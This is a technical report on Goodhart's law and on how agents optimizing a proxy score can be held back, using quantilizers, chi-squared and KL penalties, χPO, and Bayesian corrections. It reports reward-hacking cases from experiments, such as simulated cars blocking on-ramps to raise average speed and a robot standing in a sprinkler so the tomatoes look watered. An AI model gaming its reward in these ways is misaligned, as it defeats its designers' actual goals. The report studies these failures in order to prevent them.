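Gillen's scheme is stricter than the noise-weighted rule, which kept noisy, high-scoring actions at a reduced probability. Suppose φ gives each action a normal distribution with mean U(a) and standard deviation s(a), ignoring the limits at 0 and 1. The log score is then e²/(2s²) plus terms that don't depend on the error, so a bound on its average is a bound on the average of (e/s)². Repeating the squared-error derivation with this bound gives weights of γ(a)·(U(a) − λ)/s(a)², which make noisy actions less likely but never remove one that scores above λ. Gillen's scheme is all-or-nothing because step 3 measures the whole departure from γ by its largest density ratio.

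Gillen listed several weaknesses himself. When φ is confident, C is large and the bound becomes very loose. The bound is uninformative about situations that never occur under γ. The scheme also lets an agent optimize hard only when it is very certain about values, which could tempt its operators to bypass the restriction.

The table above supports the earlier objection that almost any restraint is the best reply to some adversary. The commenter who raised it was discussing this scheme and gave the KL penalty as his example. He thought the useful question was which restraint matches the robustness problem people want solved.

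Gillen agreed. He replied that the most novel part of his post was the argument that the right problem is how to get high average utility while avoiding selection for upward errors. He added that his bound has an intuitive meaning and that designers can determine it "without just guessing a number".

That is an advantage over a penalty whose strength somebody tunes by hand, but other rules share it. A single test on 1,000 plans drawn from γ would let the firm estimate the average overrating, the root-mean-square error and the log score. Limiting each one leads to a different policy. The firm could also impose all three limits together, which would leave the adversary less freedom than any one limit alone.

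### A proxy with a known correlation

Designers may find it easier to say that their proxy correlates with what they want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their theory in *Correlated Proxies* on this correlation. They argue that people who write a score usually imagine an ordinary range of behaviour and choose a score that captures the goal within it. In traffic, for instance, a higher average speed normally goes with shorter commutes. Assuming that the error stays below a fixed amount everywhere would be unrealistic, because in many of the cases they studied, the proxy was wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

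Their definition requires only that U and V be positively correlated under γ. (They write the correlation as r, but this report uses ρ because r already stands for the density ratio.) They say reward hacking occurs when an agent optimizing U achieves a lower average V than the base policy does.

The guarantee takes four steps. Measure U and V in standard deviations from their averages under γ, and call the results u and v.

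1. Let d = u − ρv. Under γ, d averages zero and has a variance of 1 − ρ².
2. Because d averages zero under γ, its average under the agent's policy is Σ γ(a)·(r(a) − 1)·d(a).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²).
4. So the average of u minus ρ times the average of v is at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Rearranging gives

average gain in V ≥ (average gain in U − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ,

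with both gains in standard deviations. This is the squared-error derivation again, with d in place of the error. The penalty contains χ² instead of 1 + χ² because d averages zero under γ, so an agent that stays at γ pays nothing.

The next table works this out for 1,000 equally likely actions, normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9. Its last column shows the gain if U and V are also jointly normal, which makes the correlation the same at every level of U.

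| Rule | Gain in U | χ² | Guaranteed gain in V | Gain in V if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 1 | +0.40 | +0.72 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 4 | +0.59 | +1.26 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 9 | +0.50 | +1.58 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 19 | +0.18 | +1.86 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −1.86 | +2.40 |
| The 99th-percentile action | 2.33 | 999 | −12.7 | +2.09 |
| Weights that rise from zero at a score of 0.43 | 1.51 | 3.9 | +0.72 | +1.36 |

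Even with a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee disappears at a q of about 4%, and a single action with a probability of 0.001 has no useful guarantee. The weighted rule does noticeably better here than any quantilizer. But the last two columns are far apart, and designers can't determine from the correlation alone which one to believe. If the relation between U and V stays the same at the top, the 99th-percentile action gains about two standard deviations, and only the top 1% does better.

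Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain can never exceed (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ times √χ². This factor shrinks as ρ falls, from 0.63 at a correlation of 0.9 to 0.27 at 0.5, so a weaker correlation does not produce a bigger gain even though the bound divides by ρ. They also prove that for any correlation between 0 and 1 there are problems where some policy improves on γ by both measures, yet no policy has a guarantee above zero. In these problems, an agent that maximizes the guarantee will avoid reward hacking but may simply imitate γ.

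The formula also needs the true correlation. In the invented example from the discussion of q, with 1,000 plans of which ten score 1 but are disasters, U and V have a correlation of 0.26. With that correlation, the formula guarantees a 10% quantilizer a gain of about 0.36 standard deviations, and its actual gain is 0.99. But a firm whose audit happened to miss the disasters would measure a perfect correlation, set the penalty to zero and maximize.

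### Experiments with correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on five tasks.

- In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars should shorten everybody's commute, but the proxy rewards average speed. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, so that the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved.
- In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
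- In a diabetes simulator, the agent gives insulin, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin.
- A chatbot writes responses that a small reward model scores, while a larger reward model stands in for true utility.
- In a small grid world, a robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes appear watered.

In every task, the proxy correlated with true reward under a sensible base policy, but maximizing the proxy led to much lower true reward than the base policy achieved.

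Four of the tasks involve long sequences of choices, so there is more than one way to compare the agent with γ. The usual approach compares the probabilities of each choice in the situations the agent reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the agent and the base policy reach each combination of situation and action, which they call the occupancy measure. The difference matters in the diabetes task, where one agent gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy did. Its individual choices looked normal, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. The guarantee applies to occupancy measures, and the researchers prove that almost none of the possible penalties on individual choices can provide a similar guarantee.

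Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure exactly in a large simulator, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. They used its output to estimate the density ratio and subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward wherever the ratio was high. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

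| Task | Base policy | Proxy maximized | KL penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

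The chatbot makes a single choice per prompt, so the two kinds of comparison are the same for it. In the diabetes task, the chi-squared penalty recovered about 86% of the difference between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it recovered only about 11%.

Much of the improvement comes from comparing occupancy instead of individual choices. A KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9 in the diabetes task and −1.25 in traffic, close to the chi-squared results. The best method in the pandemic task was a KL penalty that compared only the situations reached, which scored −10.24. For the chatbot, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. Chi-squared has its clearest advantage in the tomato task, where it scored 9.17 and KL scored 6.86 when both compared situations and actions.

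A larger reservation is that the researchers picked the best penalty strength for each method by looking at true reward, which real designers cannot observe. Their theory suggests a value, the standard deviation of U times √(1 − ρ²), but calculating it again requires knowing the correlation. They report that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked well over a wider range of strengths, which is probably the more useful result for someone who has to choose a strength without seeing V.

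### Chi-squared penalties for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a large scale. The base distribution γ is a trained model's distribution over responses to a prompt, and U comes from a reward model trained to predict human preferences. Developers often fit the reward model by reducing its squared error on responses drawn from γ, so it is natural to assume they know a limit on that error.

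How much of V an agent can capture with this knowledge depends on how well γ covers π*, the policy that one would like to match. The coverage C is the density ratio π*/γ averaged under π*, which equals 1 + χ². If π* always gives a response that γ gives once in a hundred tries, C is 100, so a high C means poor coverage.

The squared-error derivation then yields a comparison in two steps.

1. The agent's guarantee is the highest that any policy can offer, so it is at least π*'s average score minus ε√C.
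2. The proxy underrates π* by at most ε√C on average, so π*'s average score is at least its average true utility minus ε√C.

The agent therefore falls short of π* by at most 2ε√C. If γ gives the best response 1% of the time and the root-mean-square error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this shortfall is at most 0.2.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if C is at least 16, for every method there is some problem where it loses at least ε√C/4 to a policy with coverage no worse than C. In the example, that minimum loss is 0.025. A better method could therefore reduce the constant but not remove the dependence on coverage.

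#### Changing how the model trains

The same group had earlier applied the idea to training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses that people have compared, without a separate reward model. DPO contains an implicit KL penalty because it treats β·log r(a) as the score of a response, where β sets the penalty's strength. The modified method, χPO, uses β·(r(a) + log r(a)) instead.

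This changes one line of code but greatly affects how likely high-scoring responses become. If a response scores 10β on this scale, DPO makes it about 22,000 times as likely as it was under γ, while χPO makes it about eight times as likely.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the danger with four possible responses. The first is safe, with a true utility of 0.5, and γ gives it half the time. Two others are rare, with a probability of 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons in the training data. One of these is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The fourth has the remaining probability and is also worth 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then guess wrongly which one is good.

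In a calculation with n at 1,000 and β at 0.05, a wrong guess leads DPO to give the worthless rare response about 96% of the time. χPO gives it about 0.5% of the time and nearly always chooses the safe response. In this simple case, strengthening the KL penalty by raising β to 0.145 would also cut DPO's rate to about 3%. But the researchers construct a more elaborate example in which no strength of the KL penalty works well.

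They prove that χPO's shortfall against any policy π* shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is the coverage of that policy alone. Comparable results for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could learn, which may be very badly covered. The χPO theorem assumes that people's choices reflect a single underlying reward, and its constant grows exponentially with the range of that reward. If preferences can be inconsistent, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, they also prove that coverage of the best policy alone is not enough for any method.

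The experiments on χPO used a language model with about a billion parameters to summarize online posts. GPT-4o, a larger language model, judged how often these summaries were better than reference summaries.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
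| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO and χPO are indistinguishable with the standard settings in the first row. DPO gets much worse with longer training or a weaker penalty, while χPO mostly doesn't. This is good evidence that χPO is robust to badly chosen settings, at least for one small model on one task, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

#### Choosing among samples

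The 2025 paper restricts how a response is chosen from the language model's outputs, without changing the model itself. The usual method is best-of-n, which draws n responses from γ and returns the one with the highest U. Best-of-n returns any given response at most n times as often as γ does, so the average of r(a)² is at most n and the worst average overrating is at most ε√n.

A larger n finds better responses but weakens the restraint. Huang and colleagues prove that this tradeoff can make best-of-n lose an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), even with the best n, while the best possible methods lose an amount proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.001 would give losses of 0.01 and 0.001. They also prove that in some problems the loss keeps growing with n, roughly as ε√n. However, best-of-n with the right n is nearly optimal if the largest density ratio of π* is bounded, not just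 the average.

Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, carries out the squared-error rule by sampling.

1. Draw n responses from γ and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the excess scores, (U − λ)/β for responses above λ and zero for the rest, average one.
3. Go through a set of sampled responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its excess score, and return the first accepted one.

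Here β controls the restraint and n only controls how accurately the procedure follows the intended policy, so drawing more samples never pushes the result below the guarantee. With a chi-squared penalty, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/β, whereas with a KL penalty the same procedure can need a number that grows exponentially in 1/β.

The researchers compared the two methods on school mathematics, competition mathematics, and university-style questions in mathematics and chemistry, using several small language models and four reward models. For Phi-3-Mini, they ran best-of-n with 8,192 samples and chose the best β for the pessimistic method. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n reduced accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy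 by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%.

The pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours it, because the researchers tuned β but fixed n at a large value. They suggest that the differences are small because every answer in these tasks is simply right or wrong. The best policy's average and largest density ratios are then equal, and by their theory a well-tuned best-of-n should do nearly as well as any other method. They expect a clearer difference when graders also judge the reasoning behind an answer, but they left that test to future work.

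## Knowing how the errors are distributed

Every guarantee so far covers the worst case, in which an adversary chooses which actions the proxy overrates. Designers who know how often errors of each size occur don't have to plan for this worst case. They can calculate how good an action with a given score is on average, and the agent can take the action with the highest expected value, so it has no reason to randomize. With some error distributions, that action has a high score but not the highest one.

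### The conditional-expectation rule

Suppose designers know the distribution of true utilities under γ, with density f, and the distribution of errors, with density g. Suppose also that an action's error is independent of its true utility. An action with score u has true utility v exactly when its error is u − v, so Bayes' theorem gives v a weight of f(v)·g(u − v). The average true utility of actions with score u is

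m(u) = E[V | U = u] = ∫ v·f(v)·g(u − v) dv / ∫ f(v)·g(u − v) dv.

The choice rule takes two more steps.

1. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a), its average true utility is Σ p(a)·m(U(a)).
2. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the agent does best by always taking the action with the largest m.

This rule also removes the disappointment that Smith and Winkler described. *AISC team report*, by Gillen's team, includes a short proof. The agent chooses using only the scores, so the scores determine which action it takes. Given the scores, that action's average true utility is m by definition. The forecast is therefore right on average, even for an action picked because its forecast was high. For the delivery firm's ten equal plans, m is 60 minutes each, and the firm gets the 60 minutes it expects.

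In the simplest case, V and the errors are both normally distributed. Suppose V is rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under γ, and the errors have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then m(u) = u/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8u. Since m(u) rises with u, the agent should take the action with the highest score and expect V to be four-fifths of that score. A larger standard deviation for the errors makes the slope smaller but still positive, which supports Garrabrant's advice about regressional error.

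### Worked example: a curve with a peak

Now suppose 1% of the firm's plans use badly mapped roads. The errors on those plans have a standard deviation of 10, while the standard deviation for the other 99% is still 0.5. The program can't distinguish the two groups.

The expected true utility of a plan with score u is 0.8u if the plan is ordinary and u/101 if it is badly mapped. The second value is so low because almost all of a badly mapped plan's score is noise. So m(u) is the average of 0.8u and u/101, weighted by the probability of each kind of plan at that score.

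Those probabilities change quickly as the score rises. Ordinary plans have scores with a standard deviation of 1.12 and hardly ever score above 4. Badly mapped plans are rare, but their scores spread over a range nine times as wide. Ordinary plans outnumber badly mapped ones by about 25 to 1 at a score of 3, but are outnumbered by about 22 to 1 at a score of 5.

| Score u | Percentile | Chance that the plan is ordinary | Expected true utility m(u) |
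|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2 | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 95.9 | 99.5% | 1.59 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96% | 2.31 |
| 3.45 | 99.5 | 89% | 2.46 |
| 4 | 99.6 | 62% | 1.98 |
| 5 | 99.7 | 4% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 99.8 | about 0 | 0.10 |

The curve peaks near 3.45, at about the 99.5th percentile. It eventually rises again, because even a badly mapped plan is slightly better on average when it scores higher, but it doesn't get back to 2.46 until a score of about 248. That is 25 standard deviations out even for a badly mapped plan, so the agent will never see a score that high.

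This is the clearest case for Altair's suggestion of taking a fixed high-percentile action. Still, the agent should aim for the score rather than the rank. In a list of 1,000 plans, the number of badly mapped plans near the top varies by chance, so plans at the same rank in different lists can have very different scores.

| Rule, applied to 1,000 plans | Average true utility |
|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 0.2 |
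| Draw at random from the top 10% | 1.5 |
| Draw at random from the 90th to 99th percentile | 1.5 |
| Take the fifth-ranked plan | 1.8 |
| Take the tenth-ranked plan | 2.2 |
| Take the plan with the highest m | 2.4 |

The fifth-ranked plan is at the 99.5th percentile, but choosing it does worse than choosing the tenth. In about 20% of such lists, five or more plans score above 5, and the fifth-ranked plan is then almost certainly badly mapped.

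Changing q raises the quantilizer's average a little, to 1.8 when q is 2% or 3%, but the average then falls to 1.6 at 1% and 0.2 at 0.1%. Economists have studied the same reversal in screening, such as when an employer accepts every applicant whose test score exceeds a cutoff. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) strengthens a result by Lagziel and Lehrer that raising the cutoff can lower the average quality of those who pass.

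If the program could identify the badly mapped plans, it could go back to maximizing. It would divide those plans' scores by 101, multiply the other scores by 0.8 and choose the plan with the highest result, which would average about 2.9. The peak exists only because a single curve combines both kinds of plan.

Sometimes a quantilizer ends up with a nearly fixed score. *AISC team report* considers an agent that sets many continuous parameters, with a loss that grows with the squared distance from the best setting. If the base distribution is uniform around that setting and there are 1,000 parameters, only 0.7% of the quantilizer's pool has a loss more than 1% below the cutoff. Almost every draw has nearly the same score, although the settings differ. Randomizing protects the agent from an error at one particular setting, but not from errors common to all settings with that score.

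The team found something similar in stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks by making small corrections based on random batches of data. If the step size stays constant, the randomness of the batches keeps the parameters hovering some distance from the minimum. The team therefore counts stochastic gradient descent as a soft optimizer that people already use, but only conjectures that the result extends to the methods common in practice, which adjust the step size during training.

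### Which errors bend the curve

If the logarithm of the error density is concave, the curve m rises whatever the distribution of V. This condition means that the density falls at least exponentially fast away from its peak. Normal errors meet it, but the mixture in the firm's example doesn't, because its density drops steeply at first and then much more slowly.

To establish that the highest score is best, the designers have to know something about the errors as well as the distribution of V. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior* (Chambers and Healy, 2011) shows that for any distribution of V that is bounded and not constant, there is a reasonably well-behaved error distribution under which some higher score is worse news about V than a lower one.

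Weaker assumptions still limit how far a score can mislead. In *Updating Toward the Signal*, Chambers and Healy prove that if V and the error both have symmetric densities with a single peak, m(u) lies between the average of V and the score. The firm's mixture meets this condition, so a positive score never means that a plan is worse than average. But the curve can still fall towards that average. Vaeth (2025) shows that if V has a symmetric density whose logarithm is concave, and the errors are symmetric with a single peak, a noisier score always brings m closer to the average.

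*AISC team report* describes a series of numerical experiments on the shape of the curve. In the first, V and e both had generalized normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The tails of such a distribution depend on a shape parameter. A value of 2 gives a normal distribution, 1 gives a Laplace distribution, whose tails decay exponentially, and anything below 1 gives heavy tails. The team found that m rose without limit except when the error's shape parameter was at most 1 and smaller than V's, a pattern that fits the limit theorems on heavy tails.

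The paper calls all of these exceptions Goodhart's curse, but they aren't equally bad for a maximizer. Suppose V is normal and the error is Laplace. At a given high score, each extra unit of V means the error can be one unit smaller, which is e^√2 times as likely. This shifts the distribution of V up by √2, so m levels off at 1.41 but never falls. The highest score is still the best choice, though barely better than a moderately high one. If the error's shape parameter is below 1, m eventually falls back towards zero, and an agent that can search far enough should stop short of the maximum.

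In the second experiment, the errors were normal, but the team drew each action's standard deviation at random from an exponential distribution. The agent knew that distribution but not the individual standard deviations. Whether V was uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 or standard normal, the team found that the highest scores were clearly not the best choice, and that m decayed towards zero. The report gives the exponential distribution a rate of 0.3, which would make the average standard deviation 3.3, but the accompanying code uses an average of 0.3. Both versions produce heavy-tailed errors, so m decays either way, but the position of the peak depends on which version was used.

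A more extreme version multiplies Laplace errors by the sixth power of an exponential random number. Half of the actions have an error scale below about 0.1, while one in a hundred has a scale above 8,000. An agent that can't tell which actions have large error scales learns almost nothing from a very high score except that the action is one of them.

In the team's last distribution, "Goodhart's rollercoaster", errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1. This could happen if a proxy had three sources of error, each with its own bias. Suppose V is again uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. A score of 0.4 probably comes from an error near 0, so the true utility is probably near 0.4. A score of 0.6 requires an error of at least 0.1, because V never exceeds 0.5, so the error is probably near 1 and the true utility near −0.4. With the spread used in the team's code, m falls from about 0.3 to about −0.3 between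 these two scores, then rises again as the score approaches 1.5. Cutting off the top of the ranking wouldn't remove this dip, because it lies in the middle of the range.

### When the distribution is wrong

These calculations are only as accurate as the distributions that go into them. Suppose the firm believes that 1% of its plans are badly mapped, but the real share is 10%. A plan with a score of 3.45 is then worth about 1.2 on average. The best choice would have been a plan with a score near 2.7, at about the 95th percentile, which is worth about 1.8 on average.

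A firm that had programmed the rank would do far worse. With 10% of plans badly mapped, the 99.5th-percentile score is about 16.5, and plans there are worth 0.16 on average. Even the 99th-percentile action is worth only 0.13. A fixed percentile that works well at one noise level can, at another, select plans whose scores are almost entirely noise.

The firm could guard against this by accounting for its uncertainty about the share. If it thought 1% and 10% equally likely, the chance that a plan is badly mapped would be 5.5%, and the best score to aim for would be about 2.9. That choice yields 2.25 if the share is 1% and 1.74 if it is 10%. Compared with aiming for 3.45, the firm gives up about 0.2 in the first case and gains more than 0.5 in the second. The agent is still maximizing an expected value, but the added uncertainty makes it more cautious.

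In this example the firm could detect the mistake from the scores. About three plans in 1,000 should score above 5 if the noisy share is 1%, and about 31 if it is 10%. But this check works only because the firm is sure that true utilities are normally distributed.

Suppose a second firm's scores have the same distribution as in the original example, but the firm has no badly mapped roads, and all its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Instead, 1% of its plans have true utilities with a standard deviation of about 10, because some are brilliant and others are terrible. A plan that scores 5 now has an expected true utility of 4.94 instead of 0.22, and the agent should take the highest-scoring plan it can find. The agent can't tell the two firms apart from their scores, because the difference is whether wild scores come from errors or from exceptional plans. This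 supports Gillen's warning to Altair about small mistakes in the distribution of V.

A statistical shortcut called Tweedie's formula shows how much depends on the assumption about errors. If the errors are normal with a known standard deviation σ, then

m(u) = u + σ² × the slope of log h at u,

where h(u) is the density of scores. Nobody needs to know the distribution of V. Geneticists use the formula when they select the gene variants with the strongest measured effects and want to correct for having selected them, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains. With σ at 0.5, it gives the second firm the correct value of 4.94 for a score of 5. It would give the first firm the same number, which is about 22 times too high, because that firm's errors aren't normal. The formula is also hard to use at the top of the ranking, where there are few scores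 from which to estimate h.

### The case that correct beliefs are enough

If the firm had the right distributions, the agent could do no better than to maximize m. Luke Muehlhauser drew a general lesson from similar reasoning in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), and Stuart Armstrong later claimed that an agent could avoid Goodhart effects by properly representing its uncertainty about the goal. Their position rests on four premises.

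- The agent's knowledge about V takes the form of a probability distribution.
- That distribution is correct.
- Designers want the highest average V.
- The agent can calculate that average for every action it considers.

If all four hold, the two-step argument for the conditional-expectation rule applies to every kind of error. Extreme actions, tampering and hostile outsiders pose no special problem, because a correct distribution already gives them the right probabilities. An agent that deliberately chose an action with less than the highest m would only lose value.

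### Demski's objection

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional error. He grants that the argument works if the agent's distribution is correct, but doubts that it ever will be, because the world is much more complicated than any distribution an agent inside it can use.

Demski starts with the intuition that if it is unsafe to optimize one roughly right utility function, it should be unsafe to optimize a weighted average of several, because the average is just another roughly right function. The average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimization, but Demski sees this as a difference of degree.

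The firm that was unsure between 1% and 10% chose a score of 2.9. If the real share is 30%, that score is worth 1.0, while the best available score is worth 1.3. The firm's broader beliefs still help, since a score of 3.45 would be worth even less, but they don't protect it from a possibility it left out.

Demski then asks what it means to say that Bayesian reasoning removes predictable disappointment. If "predictable" means predictable from the agent's own prior, its beliefs before it sees the evidence, then the claim is true by definition. But the agent's estimates can still be too high in a way an outside observer would notice, and the agent may never correct them, however much evidence it sees. Bayesian guarantees usually require realizability, the assumption that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. An agent that considers only normally distributed errors can keep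 adjusting their standard deviation and never discover that the errors come from a mixture of distributions.

Demski suggests requiring calibration, which means that actions given the same estimate are worth that much on average. Suppose actions with estimates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower those estimates, and its new top choice might have an estimate of 0.989. The learner can make this correction without a hypothesis that explains the bias, but it needs a record of similar cases. Demski therefore thinks that calibration deals with much of regressional error but not with extremes that the agent has rarely met. The lack of records for such extremes also limits any attempt to estimate m from measured outcomes.

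Demski agreed with a commenter that a correction that preserves the ranking of options doesn't change the final choice. But inflated estimates can distort earlier decisions, such as whether to give something up to keep a set of options open.

Demski's last argument challenges the premise about averages. He thinks designers may prefer a worst-case guarantee like the quantilizer's even when they face no real opponent. A guarantee that holds for every possible error is mathematically the same as one against an adversary. He also likes that a quantilizer can safely optimize harder as its designers become more certain about the goal, because he believes imperfect knowledge justifies only a limited amount of optimization. He presents this belief as an intuition and invites readers to show where it is wrong.

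### Replies to Demski

Armstrong answered that designers could ensure the true goal is among the hypotheses by defining it as the output of a specified process for working out human preferences. Demski replied that it would be more robust not to depend on this, partly because people don't exactly have utility functions. Resolving their disagreement, which is about a set of candidate goals, would not solve the firm's problem, because even with a correct definition of "good", the firm would not know how often the map is wrong.

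Another commenter thought that a well-calibrated agent would recognize unfamiliar plans and ask people about them before acting. Asking is valuable when a plan's score varies across the plausible hypotheses, so the agent would mostly carry out plans that score well under all of them. Demski accepted that this describes a moderately capable agent. But asking takes time and effort, and at some point the agent will stop and optimize under whatever uncertainty remains. Scores vary most for unfamiliar plans, which far outnumber familiar ones. A powerful search will therefore tend to find unfamiliar plans with exceptionally high average scores, including some that are terrible under a plausible hypothesis.

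The commenter proposed that the agent should assume any unfamiliar plan is only as good as the average unfamiliar plan unless it has strong evidence otherwise. This is in effect the discount in the conditional-expectation rule. It would work if the agent knew how strongly to discount, but Demski doubts that it does.

Gillen's team tried to determine how much an agent loses by using an imperfect distribution. *AISC team report* describes a "naive" agent that maximizes expected utility under estimated beliefs. Its estimates are themselves a proxy for the correct expectation, so selecting for high values creates a second Goodhart effect. The agent could add beliefs about how wrong its beliefs are, but this would create a third. The team doubts that further layers help, because if one improved the agent's estimates, the agent must have used its knowledge poorly in the first place. They still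 hope that Bayesian reasoning leaves a smaller gap than the raw proxy does.

They illustrated this with a simulation containing safe actions, whose true utilities varied little around their average, and unsafe actions, whose true utilities varied widely. The unsafe actions made the average true utility decline at extreme proxy scores. An agent with the correct distribution could have avoided them. When they used an estimate of the distribution instead, it was close to correct for the safe actions, but the unsafe actions still caused a Goodhart effect.

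The team concluded that wrong beliefs can bring Goodhart's law back. The simulation shows how this happens, but not how often or how badly it would happen in practice. It also doesn't show that a soft optimizer would have done better, since the team left that comparison to future work.

### Dearnaley's correction

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about alignment, took a position between the two sides in 2023. He agreed that an agent shouldn't simply maximize its average estimate, but he thought any competent agent would know about the optimizer's curse and correct for it. His argument was about agents with limited computing power, whose estimates contain errors that a perfect Bayesian would not make.

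Dearnaley compares a certain payoff of 1 with a gamble. The gamble is worth about ten million under a hypothesis the agent considers 99% likely, and minus one billion under the only alternative. The exact figures are chosen so that the gamble's average is 2, so an agent that looks only at averages will take it. But if the agent has misjudged the probabilities by just one part in a billion, the certain payoff is at least as good. Dearnaley would take the certain payoff and look for a way to test the hypotheses that uses few resources. If the 1% were a precisely known physical chance, there would be nothing to investigate, and he would accept the average.

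His correction lowers each estimate by a multiple of its standard deviation before the agent compares them. The multiple grows with the number of serious contenders, as the optimizer's curse does. He subtracts two standard deviations for 40 independent options with normal errors and five for 200,000, although about 4.4 would be enough by his reasoning. The agent then drops options that have no realistic chance of winning, recounts the contenders and repeats the calculation.

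In Arbital's example of ten actions, the bad actions had the noisy estimates. Suppose the agent lowers each estimate by 1.54 times its standard deviation, since the highest of ten draws exceeds the mean by that much on average. It then picks a bad action about one time in six instead of nine times in ten, and its average result rises from about −$17 to about +$5. An agent that also knew the average value of each group would always pick a good action and earn $10.

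That improvement depends on knowing which estimates are noisy. In the firm's mixture, the program can't distinguish badly mapped plans from ordinary ones, so it would subtract the same amount from every raw score and still choose the top plan, which is worth about 0.2. A researcher who replied to an early version of the proposal pointed out more generally that the correction changes the choice only if the expected overestimate differs between actions, and he had no good idea how to work out those differences.

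Dearnaley acknowledges that real errors often have fatter tails than a normal distribution, and that options can share sources of error. Both make the right correction hard to calculate. Subtracting five standard deviations also relies on knowing the probability of errors that occur only once in millions of cases, which takes far more data than estimating the ordinary spread of the errors.

*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* rejects the premise that the agent's knowledge takes the form of a probability distribution. It argues that the proposed Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic and that expressing all uncertainty as precise probabilities is a mistake. The firm's numbers partly support this objection. The choice between a score of 3.45 and the highest score available depends on the probability that wild scores are mistakes rather than discoveries, so someone who can't say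 which they are gains little from choosing a precise probability.

Still, both sides would give much the same advice when records are plentiful. An insurer with millions of past claims may know its error distribution well enough to calculate m and act on it. A firm with a few hundred audited plans knows the middle of the distribution fairly well but has almost no information about the top 0.5%, where the peak in the example lies. It could reasonably use m over the range its records cover and reject any plan that scores above that range. In the mixture example, a firm that rejected every plan scoring above 3 would give up at most 0.15 of the best expected value, and if the noisy share were 10%, it would do better than a firm that aimed for 3.45.

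## Light and heavy tails: when pushing harder keeps paying

A firm that doesn't know its whole error distribution may still know about its tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. Sometimes it can judge this from the cause of the errors. If a traffic forecast is off because many small delays add up, an error of ten hours is practically impossible. But if someone types a road's length with the decimal point in the wrong place, the score can be off by a factor of ten or a thousand. If the errors are independent of true utility, the agent can use what it knows about the tail to decide whether to keep looking for higher scores.

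### How quickly large errors become rare

P(e > x) is the probability under γ that the error e exceeds x. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every positive a, this probability becomes far larger than exp(−ax) as x grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal errors are light-tailed, and so are errors with an exponential tail, though these are a borderline case. Heavy-tailed errors include those with a power-law tail, such as P(e > x) = 1/x³, and log-normal errors, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution.

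The table gives the chance that an error above x is also above x + 1.

| Tail of the error | x = 4 | x = 10 | x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.9% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| Exponential, exp(−x) | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| exp(−√x) | 79% | 86% | 95% |
| Power law, 1/x³ | 51% | 75% | 97% |

With normal errors, each further unit is harder to reach than the one before. With heavy-tailed errors, it gets easier.

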